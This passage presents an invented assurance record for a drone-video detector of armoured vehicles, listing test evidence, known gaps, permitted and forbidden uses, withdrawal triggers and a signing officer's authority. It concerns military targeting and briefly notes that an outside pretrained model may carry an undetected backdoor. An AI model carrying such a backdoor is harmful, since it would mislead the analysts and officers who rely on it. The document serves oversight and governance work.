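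The record below is for an invented detector of armoured vehicles, such as the one parked under trees at the start.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and purpose | Version 3.2, with its file hash. It draws an analyst's attention to armoured vehicles in drone video. |
| Evidence: training data | 60,000 images from 1,900 clips, with full provenance for 94% of them. An audit of 1,000 labels found 3% wrong (95% interval 2.1% to 4.3%). |
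| Evidence: recall | The model found 82% of 600 vehicles (79% to 85%), all from districts, a month and a supplier absent from the training data. |
| Evidence: false detections | 100 over 250 square kilometres, or 0.4 per square kilometre. |
| Evidence: civilian vehicles | The model classified none of 310 ambulances and 2 of 640 minibuses as military. Both results put the failure rate below 1%, averaged over the tested conditions. |
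| Evidence: human review | At 20 seconds per box, reviewers rejected 176 of 200 planted errors, or 88% (83% to 92%). |
| Evidence: law and policy | Lawyers reviewed this version for the conditions below. The record names the policies in force on that date. |
| Gaps | No images of snow. Only 41 vehicles in thermal video. Few burnt-out vehicles. The pretrained model came from an outside publisher, and nobody has seen its training data. A scan found no backdoor but cannot rule one out. |
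| Permitted use | Daylight cameras at 80 to 120 metres, over farmland and woodland in the listed districts, from April to October. Each analyst reviews at most 180 boxes an hour. Before anyone proposes a strike, a second person confirms the target from a recent source other than the model. |
| Forbidden use | Snow, towns, thermal video alone, damage assessment, and any weapon that selects its own targets. |
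| Withdraw at once if | The model contributed to a strike that harmed civilians or friendly forces; anyone finds signs of tampering in its data or files; or the log of its detections stops working. |
| Suspend and retest if | It finds fewer than 70 of 100 consecutive confirmed vehicles; false detections exceed 1 per square kilometre over any 50 square kilometres; or the drones get a new camera. |
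| Retrain if | More than a tenth of the enemy vehicles seen in a week have camouflage or markings absent from the training data. The retrained model needs a new test and a new record. |
| Expiry and responsibility | 31 October, or the release of the next version if that is sooner. A named officer signs the record and has the authority to withdraw the model without asking the unit that uses it. |
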